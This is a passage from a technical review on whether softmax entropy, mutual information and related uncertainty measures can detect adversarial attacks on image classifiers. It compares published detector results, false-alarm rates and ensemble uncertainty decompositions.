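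The researchers plotted average entropy against the perturbation budget. The reinforcement-trained network had higher entropy than the other two throughout, and it stayed less confident even when it was wrong. As in Ma and colleagues' comparison, each point shows the end of a separate attack, not a step within one. Different logit scales could explain part of the gap.

Under PGD with 250 steps and a Euclidean budget of 7, the supervised network kept 5 percent accuracy and the reinforcement-trained one kept 56 percent. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients. On the supervised network, successive attack gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the reinforcement-trained network, the similarity was low or negative, at about −0.2, so the attack's steps partly cancelled each other. Its gradients were also about a sixth as large as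 the supervised network's.

The accuracies at other budgets suggest that the attack may stall on the reinforcement-trained network. A larger budget should help an attack that moves in a useful direction, but raising it 28-fold, from 0.25 to 7, reduced this network's accuracy only from 75 to 56 percent. The same increase reduced the supervised network's accuracy from 75 to 5 percent.

Other attacks confirm that the errors were there to be found:

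| Attack | Supervised accuracy (%) | Reinforcement-trained accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, Euclidean budget 7 | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD, 8/255 per pixel | 13.4 | 15.8 |
| AutoAttack, Auto-PGD part | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| AutoAttack, random-search part | 11.6 | 12.0 |

AutoAttack is meant to be stronger than the first PGD test, but the supervised network did better under it, so only results in the same row can be safely compared. In the AutoAttack rows, the 51-point advantage almost disappears. Images made by attacking the supervised network also worked against the reinforcement-trained network, reducing its accuracy to 8.3 percent.

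Entropy even ranks two of these networks in the wrong order. The adversarially trained network had lower entropy than the reinforcement-trained one, but it kept 24.9 percent accuracy under the Auto-PGD part of AutoAttack, compared with 16.7 percent. A reader who took high entropy after PGD as a sign of robustness would have picked the weaker model. (Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave 36.3 percent, so the method may still be useful as an addition.)

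### Less certain examples in adversarial training

Adversarial training can keep entropy high for a better reason. The attack may use up its perturbation budget before the model becomes confident in a wrong class. This probably happened often with Durgule's adversarially trained networks, since their average loss was still low at the end of PGD. Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, asked whether it is worth encouraging adversarially trained models to be uncertain on attacked images.

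Zhang and colleagues started from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images typically peaks during adversarial training and then declines as training continues. They compared the network at its peak with the network at the end of training. On attacked training images, the final network put its predictions mostly on the correct class, while the peak network was less certain. Low entropy here accompanies a failed attack, because the final network has learned to resist attacks on the images it trained on. On new attacked images, it does worse than the peak network.

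The measure of certainty is the variance of the logits for each attacked image, averaged over the images. This variance is related to entropy but not equivalent to it. For example, a ten-class output with one logit at 6.8 and nine at 0 has the same variance as one with five logits at 4.08 and five at 0, but their entropies are 0.08 and 1.69 nats.

Their method begins each round of training with an added step that adjusts the network's weights to reduce certainty on attacked images. It then generates new adversarial examples with the adjusted network and trains on those. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 39.7 to 42.8 percent, and peak accuracy from 45.7 to 48.2 percent. These gains hold under a strong attack, unlike the advantage of the reinforcement-trained network. Accuracy on clean images also rose.

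Zhang and colleagues also tried entropy in place of variance. Final accuracy under 20-step PGD was 44.3 percent with entropy, 45.6 percent with variance and 41.5 percent with ordinary adversarial training, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on which measure is used. They also examined two existing remedies for robust overfitting, one that perturbs the weights during training and one that encourages consistent predictions across altered copies of an image. Both lowered certainty as a side effect, and adding the new step to either raised accuracy under AutoAttack further, by about one point.

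More uncertainty did not always improve robustness. In one experiment, an overfitted network was trained for one more round with increasingly large certainty-reducing steps. Certainty kept falling as the steps grew, but robust accuracy improved only up to a step size of about 1.3 and then declined.

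## How well entropy separates attacked images from clean ones

Entropy is high after attacks that stop at the boundary and usually low after attacks that keep raising the loss. A detector based on entropy has to treat either high or low values as the sign of an attack, and the wrong choice makes it worse than guessing. Published results range from good separation to almost complete reversal, depending on the attack, its strength and the dataset.

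### Choosing a threshold and a direction

A threshold detector computes one score for each image and flags the image if the score passes a fixed cut-off. Defenders rarely know which attacks to expect, so *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets the cut-off using only clean images. The method scores a held-out set of clean images and picks the value that only a chosen share of them, such as 2 percent, exceed. About 2 percent of new clean images will then cause a false alarm, if they resemble the held-out ones. The score in that paper counts active internal features, but the same procedure works for entropy.

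The detector could flag the 2 percent of clean images with the highest entropy or the 2 percent with the lowest. The better choice depends on the attack, however, so it can't be made from clean images alone.

The earlier three-class example of a loss-maximising attack shows how much this matters. Suppose a detector treats high entropy as suspicious, and the clean images it has to pass have entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 0.107, 0.30 and 0.60 nats. If every attacked image follows the path in the example, the AUROC depends on when the attack stops:

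| Last step | Prediction | Entropy (nats) | Clean images with lower entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 0.107 | 2, plus 1 tied | 0.5 |
| 1 | Right | 0.522 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Wrong | 0.645 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | Wrong | 0.171 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.035 | 1 | 0.2 |

The detector separates attacked images from clean ones perfectly just after the label flips, but two steps later it does worse than guessing. Reversing its rule would raise the last score from 0.2 to 0.8 but lower the score at step 2 from 1.0 to 0.

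Kalita and Singh measured this reversal in October 2026, using low top probability instead of high entropy as the sign of an attack. Across 14 models, the AUROC under PGD was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. A detector that flagged high confidence would have scored 0.977 at the largest budget. But it would have failed almost completely against the plain Carlini–Wagner attack, because low confidence identified those images almost perfectly in 2017 tests by Pang, Du and colleagues.

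### Results from 2017 to 2020

Older studies had already found that the direction could change with the dataset. Däubener and Fischer (2020), in *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification*, tested networks that draw their weights at random from a learned distribution and average the outputs of 100 draws. They trained the same small architecture on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in two ways: by variational inference, a common method for Bayesian networks, and by directly maximising the likelihood of the averaged output. They attacked the first 1,000 test images with PGD at a strength of 0.25, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. These are the average AUROCs when high entropy counts as suspicious:

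| Dataset | Maximum likelihood | Variational inference |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.742 | 0.697 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.537 | 0.348 |

The same rule was moderately useful for digits and close to or below chance for clothing. One possible explanation is that the networks misclassified about 14 percent of clean clothing images, compared with less than 3 percent of clean digits, and misclassified images tend to have high entropy. But when Däubener and Fischer compared only correctly classified clean images with successful attacks, the Fashion-MNIST scores rose only to 0.588 and 0.373. Errors on clean images therefore explain little of the gap. (As in Li and Gal's tests, this entropy also reflects disagreement between the draws.)

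Attack strength can also change whether attacked images have higher or lower entropy than clean ones. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) studied four Dirichlet-based models, which predict a distribution over sets of class probabilities instead of a single set. They used the differential entropy of that distribution, which measures how spread out it is, and expected larger perturbations to be easier to detect.

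They scored detection by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are attacked, and recall is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags. With equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, guessing gives an area of about 50 percent. The lowest possible value is well above zero. If every attacked input scores below every clean one, precision at recall $r$ is $r/(1+r)$, and the area is

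$$\int_0^1 \frac{r}{1+r}\,dr = 1 - \ln 2 \approx 31\%$$

The results under PGD, in percent, were:

| Model and dataset | Radius 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet, CIFAR-10 | 63.4 | 66.9 | 42.1 | 32.9 | 31.6 | 31.2 |
| DDNet, CIFAR-10 | 55.8 | 60.5 | 57.3 | 38.7 | 32.3 | 31.4 |
| PriorNet, CIFAR-10 | 53.3 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 49.2 | 42.2 | 35.4 |
| EvNet, CIFAR-10 | 48.4 | 46.9 | 46.3 | 46.3 | 44.5 | 42.5 |
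| PostNet, Sensorless | 47.7 | 42.3 | 36.9 | 48.5 | 85.0 | 99.0 |

On CIFAR-10, three of the models detected attacked images better as the radius grew to 0.2, then worse at larger radii. At a radius of 4, PostNet and DDNet were close to the 31 percent minimum, so they assigned almost every attacked image lower uncertainty than almost every clean one. Each column shows the end of a separate attack, but the pattern is consistent with uncertainty rising and then falling.

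PostNet showed the opposite trend on Sensorless at large radii. Sensorless is a table of measurements that, unlike pixel values, have no upper or lower limit. PostNet estimates how densely the training data fill the region around an input, and Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that this estimate works better for tabular data. A large enough perturbation could then move an input far from all the training data, where PostNet would detect it. They also found that PostNet and DDNet detected FGSM better than PGD, and that adversarial training did not improve detection for any of the models.

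Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, varied the attack's confidence directly. They set the Carlini–Wagner confidence parameter to 0 for low-confidence attacks and 50 for high-confidence ones, and drew it at random from the odd numbers 1 to 29 for a mixed set. They then trained four detectors on 1,000 images from mixed-confidence attacks, along with the clean originals. Their own detector, ML-LOO, masks one pixel at a time and measures how unevenly the masking affects the output and neurons in the middle layers. The other three use features inside the network, in one case together with an estimate of the model's uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, their AUROCs were:

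| Detector | Low confidence | Mixed | High confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.829 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.445 | 0.649 | 0.816 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.641 | 0.640 | 0.966 |
| ML-LOO | 0.711 | 0.840 | 0.988 |

All four detectors did best on high-confidence attacks, which an entropy detector that flagged high values would have missed. ML-LOO also detected low-confidence images well when trained for them, scoring 0.995 when Yang and colleagues trained and tested it on the standard Carlini–Wagner attack. Covering both kinds of attack with one detector was harder, and even training on mixed examples didn't solve the problem.

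*SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) converts the activations of a late layer into coarse codes and compares them with stored codes from clean and attacked images. Adversarial examples that made the network confident in a wrong label tended to have more abnormal codes, which made them easier to detect. DeepFool's examples, which barely cross the decision boundary, were sometimes hard to distinguish from clean images.

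Lu and colleagues therefore added a low-confidence check that rejects an image if the runner-up class has more than a quarter of the leading class's probability. This requires a logit margin of at least $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. On CIFAR-10, the check rejected 7.2 percent of clean images and 44 to 63 percent of images from attacks designed to fool both the classifier and SafetyNet's own detector.

The same check did much worse when the attacker had to fool a different detector, a small neural network attached to the classifier. The check rejected only 4.0 and 5.5 percent of the images from two of the four attacks, less than the share of clean images it rejected. The attacker could get past the neural network while keeping the classifier confident. How well a low-confidence check works therefore depends on what else constrains the attacker.

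### Flagging both extremes

A detector can also flag images whose entropy is either below a lower limit or above an upper one. TRIM, a method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, does this for classifiers that distinguish AI-generated images from real ones. Successful attacks that used the network's gradients tended to leave low entropy, while those without access to gradients often left high entropy. When TRIM flags an image, it reverses the predicted label, since there are only two classes.

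With two classes, a lead of 5 logits for the wrong class gives the same entropy as a lead of 5 for the right one. An attack can therefore push an image past the point where the two classes tie and stop when its entropy returns to the clean value. Any entropy limits that flag the attacked image will also flag the original.

Zhang and colleagues tested this weakness on four classifiers, each with two datasets, using PGD at a budget of 1/255 and the Carlini–Wagner attack at confidence 0. They chose these settings to keep entropy in the normal range. With the entropy limits alone, average accuracy under the two attacks was between 14 and 37 percent, depending on the classifier and dataset. The failures against Carlini–Wagner are surprising, because an exact two-way tie has the highest entropy a two-class model can produce, 0.693 nats. Those images may have ended some way past the tie, or the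 upper limit may have been too close to this maximum to catch them.

TRIM's second check randomly blurs, crops and flips the image, and reverses the label if the output changes too much. With both checks, average accuracy under the same attacks rose to between 58 and 91 percent. Comparing outputs before and after altering the image was thus much more informative than the entropy of the original output alone. TRIM also reduced accuracy on clean images by 0.6 to 10.1 percentage points, because it sometimes reversed correct labels.

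### Measuring entropy while part of the image is hidden

Hiding parts of an image is another way to test how stable its classification is. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a small dark square across the image from left to right and top to bottom. At each position, they run the classifier and compute the entropy of its output. The average over all $n$ positions is the sliding-mask confidence entropy:

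$$H_{\text{SMCE}}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ when the square is in position $i$. The logarithm is to base 2, so the result is in bits (1 bit is 0.693 nats). The detector flags values above a threshold, which is 0.1 bits (0.07 nats) by default.

Tests of the method used CIFAR-10 images and ten attacks. The results below are for an 18-layer network with 96 percent accuracy, using a 7-by-7-pixel mask that covers about 5 percent of the image. The false alarm rate is calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming each test used equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

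| Attack | Attacked images flagged (%) | Clean images flagged (%) | Detection accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97 | 5 | 96.0 |
| DeepFool | 95 | 15 | 90.0 |
| FGSM | 93 | 22 | 85.5 |
| PGD | 75 | 23 | 76.0 |
| Auto-PGD | 82 | 32 | 75.0 |
| Basic iterative method | 81 | 56 | 62.5 |

These figures are optimistic because Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each attack separately, while a real detector would need one threshold for all attacks. With the threshold fixed at 0.1, they report accuracy above 75 percent for most attacks, but not for the basic iterative method or for an attack that changes a single pixel.

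The method works worst on the iterative attacks that keep raising the loss. Li and colleagues note that, even with masking, the entropies of those images are close to those of clean images. They also compare the 76 percent detection accuracy under PGD with the roughly 47 percent of attacks that adversarially trained networks resist, but the two numbers aren't comparable. Random guessing would give a detector 50 percent accuracy on an evenly split test and a ten-class classifier only 10 percent.

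Detection also depended on the classifier's accuracy. When the same network had a classification accuracy of only 80.8 percent, detection accuracy fell to 73.5 percent for DeepFool and 62 percent for PGD. A less accurate network's outputs have higher entropy on clean images too, which makes clean images harder to separate from attacked ones.

Li and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are unstable because they lie close to decision boundaries. Masking can reveal a nearby boundary even when the entropy of the full image is low. For example, a clean image and an attacked one might both have a two-class logit margin of 5, and so an entropy of 0.06 bits. Of four possible mask positions, three leave both margins unchanged, and the fourth lowers the clean image's margin to 4 and the attacked image's to zero. Averaged over the four positions, the entropy is 0.08 bits for the clean image and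 0.29 bits for the attacked one, which puts them on opposite sides of the 0.1 threshold.

However, a sensitive image was not necessarily close to the boundary in pixel distance. Darkening a 7-by-7 patch is a large change compared with a budget of 8/255. It may also remove part of the attacker's perturbation, which would weaken the prediction of the wrong class even if the image were well past the boundary. This could explain why the method detects some PGD images even though Roth and colleagues found that PGD examples are, on average, further from the boundary than clean images.

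The formula averages the entropies of separate outputs, so it doesn't directly measure whether the predicted label changes. If the classifier assigns 99.9 percent probability to "cat" for half the mask positions and to "dog" for the rest, the score is close to zero, while the entropy of the averaged output would be about 1 bit.

Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026), in *AEGIS*, also count label changes. Their system makes ten altered copies of each image, for example by flipping, blurring or covering parts of it. It combines the copies' average entropy with four other measures of instability and the output of a separate network trained to recognise five kinds of attack. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.961 for FGSM, 0.942 for PGD and 0.883 for geometric distortions such as rotation. Removing all five instability measures lowered the overall AUROC from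 0.921 to 0.887, so most of the performance didn't depend on them. Boughdiri and colleagues give no result for entropy alone.

They also report an average entropy of 0.23 for clean images and 1.45 for PGD images, measured in the part of the system that sorts images into clean and five types of attack. These values don't show that PGD left the original image classifier uncertain, so they don't necessarily contradict the low entropies found elsewhere after PGD attacks.

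Kalita and Singh give the clearest comparison between instability and confidence at a single point. Their consistency score measures how stable a prediction is under mild changes to the image. Low consistency still identified attacked images under the same PGD attacks that reversed the confidence detector, though its AUROC fell from 0.83 at a budget of 2/255 to 0.80 at 4/255 and 0.73 at 8/255.

The consistency score is a better signal than confidence against ordinary PGD, but an attacker who knows about it can manipulate it in the same way. When Kalita and Singh adapted the attack to make its images stable, the AUROC fell to 0.09 at 4/255 and 0.05 at 8/255, because the attacked images had become more stable than clean ones.

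### False alarms when attacks are rare

Most of these tests used about as many attacked images as clean ones, or more. The AEGIS test set had five attacked images for every clean one. In ordinary use, attacks may be rare, and then even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detections. If a share $\pi$ of inputs are attacked, and the detector flags a share $r$ of attacked inputs and $f$ of clean ones, the precision is

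$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

The table applies this formula to four published results. The AEGIS row uses only the network that identifies the kind of attack, and the ML-LOO row uses mixed-confidence Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | Attacked flagged (%) | Clean flagged (%) | Precision if half are attacked (%) | Precision if 1 in 1,000 is attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding mask, JSMA | 97 | 5 | 95 | 1.9 |
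| Sliding mask, PGD | 75 | 23 | 77 | 0.3 |
| AEGIS, first stage | 89.6 | 3.8 | 96 | 2.3 |
| ML-LOO | 25 | 1 | 96 | 2.4 |

If one image in a thousand were an attack, at least 97 percent of the alarms in every row would be false. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. It also averages over all thresholds, including many that would cause too many false alarms. ML-LOO had an AUROC of 0.840 in this test, but it caught only a quarter of the attacks when Yang and colleagues limited false alarms to 1 percent of clean images.

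The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether the detector flags high or low entropy. Ma and colleagues found that errors on clean images became more common as entropy rose. A detector that flags high entropy will therefore stop some ordinary mistakes along with the attacks, while one that flags low entropy mostly interrupts the clean predictions most likely to be right.

If one image in a thousand is an attack and a detector catches 90 percent of attacks, it can flag only about 0.09 percent of clean images, or roughly one in 1,100, before false alarms outnumber real ones. Measuring a rate that low takes many thousands of clean images.

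## Doubt within a model and disagreement between models

When a detector averages the outputs of several models, the average can have high entropy either because each model is unsure of the class or because the models are confident in different classes. The difference matters because a harmless but ambiguous image makes every model unsure, while an attacked image can leave the models confident but in disagreement.

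### Splitting the entropy of an average

Suppose $T$ models give the outputs $p_1, \dots, p_T$ for one input, and $\bar p$ is their average. Then

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) + I, \qquad I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_{t,i}\ln\frac{p_{t,i}}{\bar p_i}$$

The total entropy on the left is the average entropy of the individual models plus the mutual information $I$, which measures how far their outputs differ from the average. Mutual information is zero if all the outputs are identical and positive otherwise. Here are two pairs of models with the same total entropy:

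| Model A | Model B | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy of the models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

The first pair of outputs would be appropriate for a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, which would stay ambiguous even with more training data. The second could come from an input unlike anything in the training data, so training hasn't forced the models to agree on it. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

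Ideally, the average would cover every network that is plausible given the training data, weighted by how plausible it is. This is infeasible for large networks, so researchers average over a sample instead. Monte Carlo dropout gets its sample from repeated runs of one trained network, while a deep ensemble uses several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. In both cases, the mutual information is the entropy of the averaged output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs.

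These estimates can miss some of the uncertainty. The mutual information of $T$ outputs can't exceed $\ln T$, and it is always zero for a single network run without dropout. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the members of a deep ensemble disagree only because of randomness in training. Their disagreement therefore doesn't include the changes a different sample of training data would have caused.

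Some detectors, including the one Tuna and colleagues used, measure the variance between predictions instead. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) shows that this variance, summed over the classes, is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. In practice, the two often rank inputs similarly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), Kendall's tau between mutual information and the standard deviation of the predictions was 0.85 to 0.98 for dropout networks.

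The approximation is much worse for confident outputs. If two models assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the first of two classes, the mutual information in nats and the summed variance are both about 0.020. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97, the mutual information is 0.0027 nats and the summed variance is 0.0002.

### Ambiguous images as false alarms

Smith and Gal hypothesize that natural images occupy a small, connected part of pixel space, the image manifold, and that adversarial examples lie off it. The training data barely constrain a network's output there, so networks that are plausible given those data should make different predictions. Total entropy should also rise off the manifold, but it can be just as high for an ambiguous natural image. A detector based on total entropy would then flag a badly written 7 as an attack.

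To test this, Smith and Gal blended pairs of MNIST digits from different classes in two ways. The first was to average their pixels, which gives an image unlike the training digits. The second was to average their codes from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and can decode it back into an image. Decoding the averaged code gives an image that still looks like a digit but could belong to either class.

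Total entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information peaked clearly for the pixel blends but stayed roughly constant along the path between codes. A comparison of 3,000 halfway blends showed the same difference. Unlike total entropy, mutual information could therefore distinguish an unfamiliar image from an ambiguous one.

A detector that flags high mutual information would raise false alarms on the pixel blends, which are not attacks. Random noise can cause the same problem. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that Bayesian networks were uncertain about attacked images in much the same way as they were about images with random Gaussian noise.

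Smith and Gal also mapped a two-dimensional space of codes by decoding each point and classifying the resulting image. Between the clusters of training digits, total entropy was high and mutual information low, as expected for ambiguous digits. Further out, the map had holes where the dropout network confidently classified meaningless shapes, including one that it classified as a 2. An attacker could look for images in these holes.

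Smith and Gal suggest that dropout produces variations on one trained network and so misses very different networks that fit the data equally well. Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights filled some of the holes. Better sampling may also help with attacks. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) cites earlier work in which networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but more faithful sampling method, tended to be highly uncertain about adversarial examples. But *Attacking Bayes* (2024) re-examines such claims and notes that they come largely from outside mainstream research on adversarial examples.

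### How an attack affects both measures

An attack can lower total entropy even when it isn't designed to. Smith and Gal explain that the attack raises a wrong class's probability or lowers the original class's, and because probabilities sum to one, the output becomes more concentrated. As in the earlier worked examples, the output becomes more concentrated only after the input passes the entropy peak.

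Low total entropy also limits mutual information, which can't exceed the total because the models' average entropy can't be negative. If an attack reduces the total to 0.04 nats, at most 0.04 nats of disagreement remain.

Mutual information can still identify an attack that lowers total entropy, provided that the model's runs disagree less on clean images. Suppose a dropout network classifies an unclear photograph of a cat twice and gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 both times. The total entropy is 0.50 nats, and the mutual information is zero because the runs agree. For an attacked photograph, the two runs give the wrong class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.93. The total entropy is 0.17 nats and the mutual information is 0.013 nats. Mutual information therefore correctly ranks the attacked image as more suspicious than the clean one, even though its total entropy is lower.

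### Smith and Gal's test on cats and dogs

Smith and Gal looked for this effect in photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. The rest of the network did not vary between runs. They compared two versions of the network, one without dropout at test time and one that averaged 20 dropout runs, and attacked each separately.

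The clean set contained ordinary test images and test images with added Gaussian noise. The attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method, and a version of the iterative method with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. The table gives the AUROC when a high value counts as suspicious, and the share of attacks that changed the dropout version's label.

| Attack and budget | Entropy, no dropout | Total entropy, dropout | Mutual information, dropout | Labels changed (%) |
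|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative, 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90 |
| Basic iterative, 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 92 |
| Momentum iterative, 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 92 |
| Momentum iterative, 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 91 |
| FGSM, 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56 |
| FGSM, 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 55 |

Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information was useful. They attribute the low scores for total entropy to the many ambiguous clean photographs and to the model's greater confidence on attacked ones.

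However, an AUROC of 0.048 is still informative, because flagging low total entropy instead of high would have given AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 against the iterative attacks, well above the 0.66 to 0.73 for mutual information. Mutual information had the advantage in this test because it tended to be higher for adversarial images, as expected, even though it separated them from clean images less well. A defender who didn't know the attack would still have reason to prefer mutual information, because a rule that flags low entropy misses attacks that stop at the decision boundary.

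Mutual information was nearly useless for detecting FGSM examples. Smith and Gal suspected this was because FGSM rarely changed the label, but counting only the successful attacks lowered the scores further, to 0.497 and 0.491.

### The 2024 comparison of measures

In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues tested a wider set of measures on image datasets including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They drew ten models at a time from deep ensembles, from dropout, or from a Laplace approximation, which samples last-layer weights from a normal distribution around the trained values. They attacked a single network with FGSM and PGD at a budget of 8/255. The clean set contained only images that this network classified correctly, and the attacked set contained only adversarial images that fooled it.

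Images attacked with FGSM had higher entropy than clean ones, especially in the averaged output. Total entropy and the average entropy of the models were the best detectors. Measures of disagreement between models did worse with all three sampling methods, which surprised the researchers.

Under PGD, the order reversed. The attacked network's own entropy was lower on attacked images than on clean ones, so flagging images with high entropy did worse than guessing. The entropy of the average was slightly higher on attacked images, and measures of disagreement detected attacks best.

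Schweighofer and colleagues then repeated the PGD test, this time assuming that attacked images are less uncertain. The attacked network's own entropy now detected them better than chance, but nearly all the other measures did worse than chance. So even for one attack, no single assumption about whether attacks raise or lower uncertainty works for every measure.

The results under PGD make sense if the attack fools the targeted network but not all the others. Suppose ten networks each give one of two classes a probability of 0.99:

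| Networks fooled | Attacked network's entropy | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Only the attacked one | 0.056 | 0.342 | 0.286 |
| Five | 0.056 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| All ten | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The attacked network's entropy is the same in every row. The networks disagree when the attack fools some of them, but not when it fools them all. FGSM's single step may instead leave many networks with uncertain predictions, which would raise their average entropy more than their disagreement.

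Much of the apparent conflict with Smith and Gal comes from comparing different attacks. In both studies, mutual information or related measures detected FGSM poorly but detected iterative attacks better than total entropy did, if high values count as suspicious. The studies do disagree about total entropy. In the 2024 study, it was useful against FGSM, and iterative attacks raised it slightly. In Smith and Gal's experiments on cats and dogs, it was near chance against FGSM, and iterative attacks lowered it sharply.

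One likely reason is that the attacks had different targets. Schweighofer and colleagues attacked one network and measured the average of ten, while Smith and Gal attacked the dropout version, whose 20 runs shared almost all their weights. An attack on the average has to make the average prediction wrong, which favours images that fool most of the runs. Schweighofer and colleagues expected attacks on the average to give similar results, because adversarial examples often fool other networks of the same design. The low entropies on cats and dogs give some reason to doubt this.

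The studies also used different clean images. Smith and Gal included noisy and misclassified photographs, many of which probably had high entropy. Schweighofer and colleagues removed misclassified images, which probably also removed many of the ambiguous images that cause false alarms. Neither study changed these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown.

### Whether one network can reveal what it doesn't know

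Running a single network takes less compute than running several, but Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that one network's softmax entropy can't reliably reveal a lack of knowledge. Their proof compares two inputs with similar total entropy across an ensemble. If the models disagree more about the first input, the identity above means that their average entropy must be lower on it. At least one model must then have lower entropy on the first input, even though the ensemble knows less about it.

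In the table of model pairs at the start of this section, both models have lower entropy in the second row. In general, the proof guarantees lower entropy for at least one model, and only when the total entropies are close. The proof therefore shows that a single network can rank inputs wrongly, but it doesn't show that most networks will.

Mukhoti and colleagues illustrate the problem with five networks trained on the same one-dimensional data. Where the data were ambiguous, every network had high entropy. In a gap without training data, some networks had high entropy and others had low entropy. Total entropy was high in both places, but mutual information was high only in the gap.

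They also built Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous digits to the ordinary ones. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the ambiguous digits were made by blending the codes of two digits, much like Smith and Gal's decoded blends. A network trained on the combined set had high softmax entropy for the ambiguous digits, as it should, but its entropy took almost any value for clothing images, which it had never seen.

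This affected how well a network could be used to select its own training data. When the highest-entropy images were labeled from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every ordinary one, accuracy never got much above 50 percent. Labeling images whose last-layer features were unlike those already seen gave 70 percent accuracy with 240 labels. The density of these features is also computed from a single network, so the limitation comes from the softmax output rather than from using one network.

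Standard benchmarks partly hide the problem because they contain few ambiguous images. When doubt within each model is low, total entropy mostly reflects disagreement between the models. The table gives AUROCs for separating familiar from unfamiliar images with ensembles of five networks for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-O contains objects from outside ImageNet's classes.

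| Familiar and unfamiliar images | One network's entropy | Ensemble total entropy | Ensemble mutual information | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.944 | 0.977 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 0.884 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 0.911 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O (ResNet-50) | 0.507 | 0.512 | 0.555 | 0.594 |

Later results are mixed on which ensemble measure is better. Schweighofer and colleagues found that total entropy detected unfamiliar images much better than disagreement did, and suggested that this was because their datasets had little noise. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), mutual information was more informative for telling CIFAR-10 images from the CIFAR-100 images used in training. The top probability was better for deciding which predictions to trust, because mistakes on familiar images also come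 from ambiguity.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, defend using a single network to measure uncertainty. They report that softmax confidence alone typically scores between 0.75 and 0.99 at detecting unfamiliar images, and that methods designed to measure uncertainty usually add only 0.01 to 0.05. They argue that softmax confidence works because training turns a network into a filter for the features that distinguish its classes. Unfamiliar images usually contain fewer of these features, or odd combinations of them. This weakens the last layer's activations, which shrinks the logits and raises entropy, as a higher temperature would.

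To test the filter, Pearce and colleagues gave a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 by 9 pixels. The patterns it classified most confidently all had features resembling digits. Across five image datasets, the output entropy of an 18-layer network detected unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.884, compared with 0.926 for feature density. They attribute most of the remaining errors to unfamiliar images that produce the same last-layer features as familiar ones.

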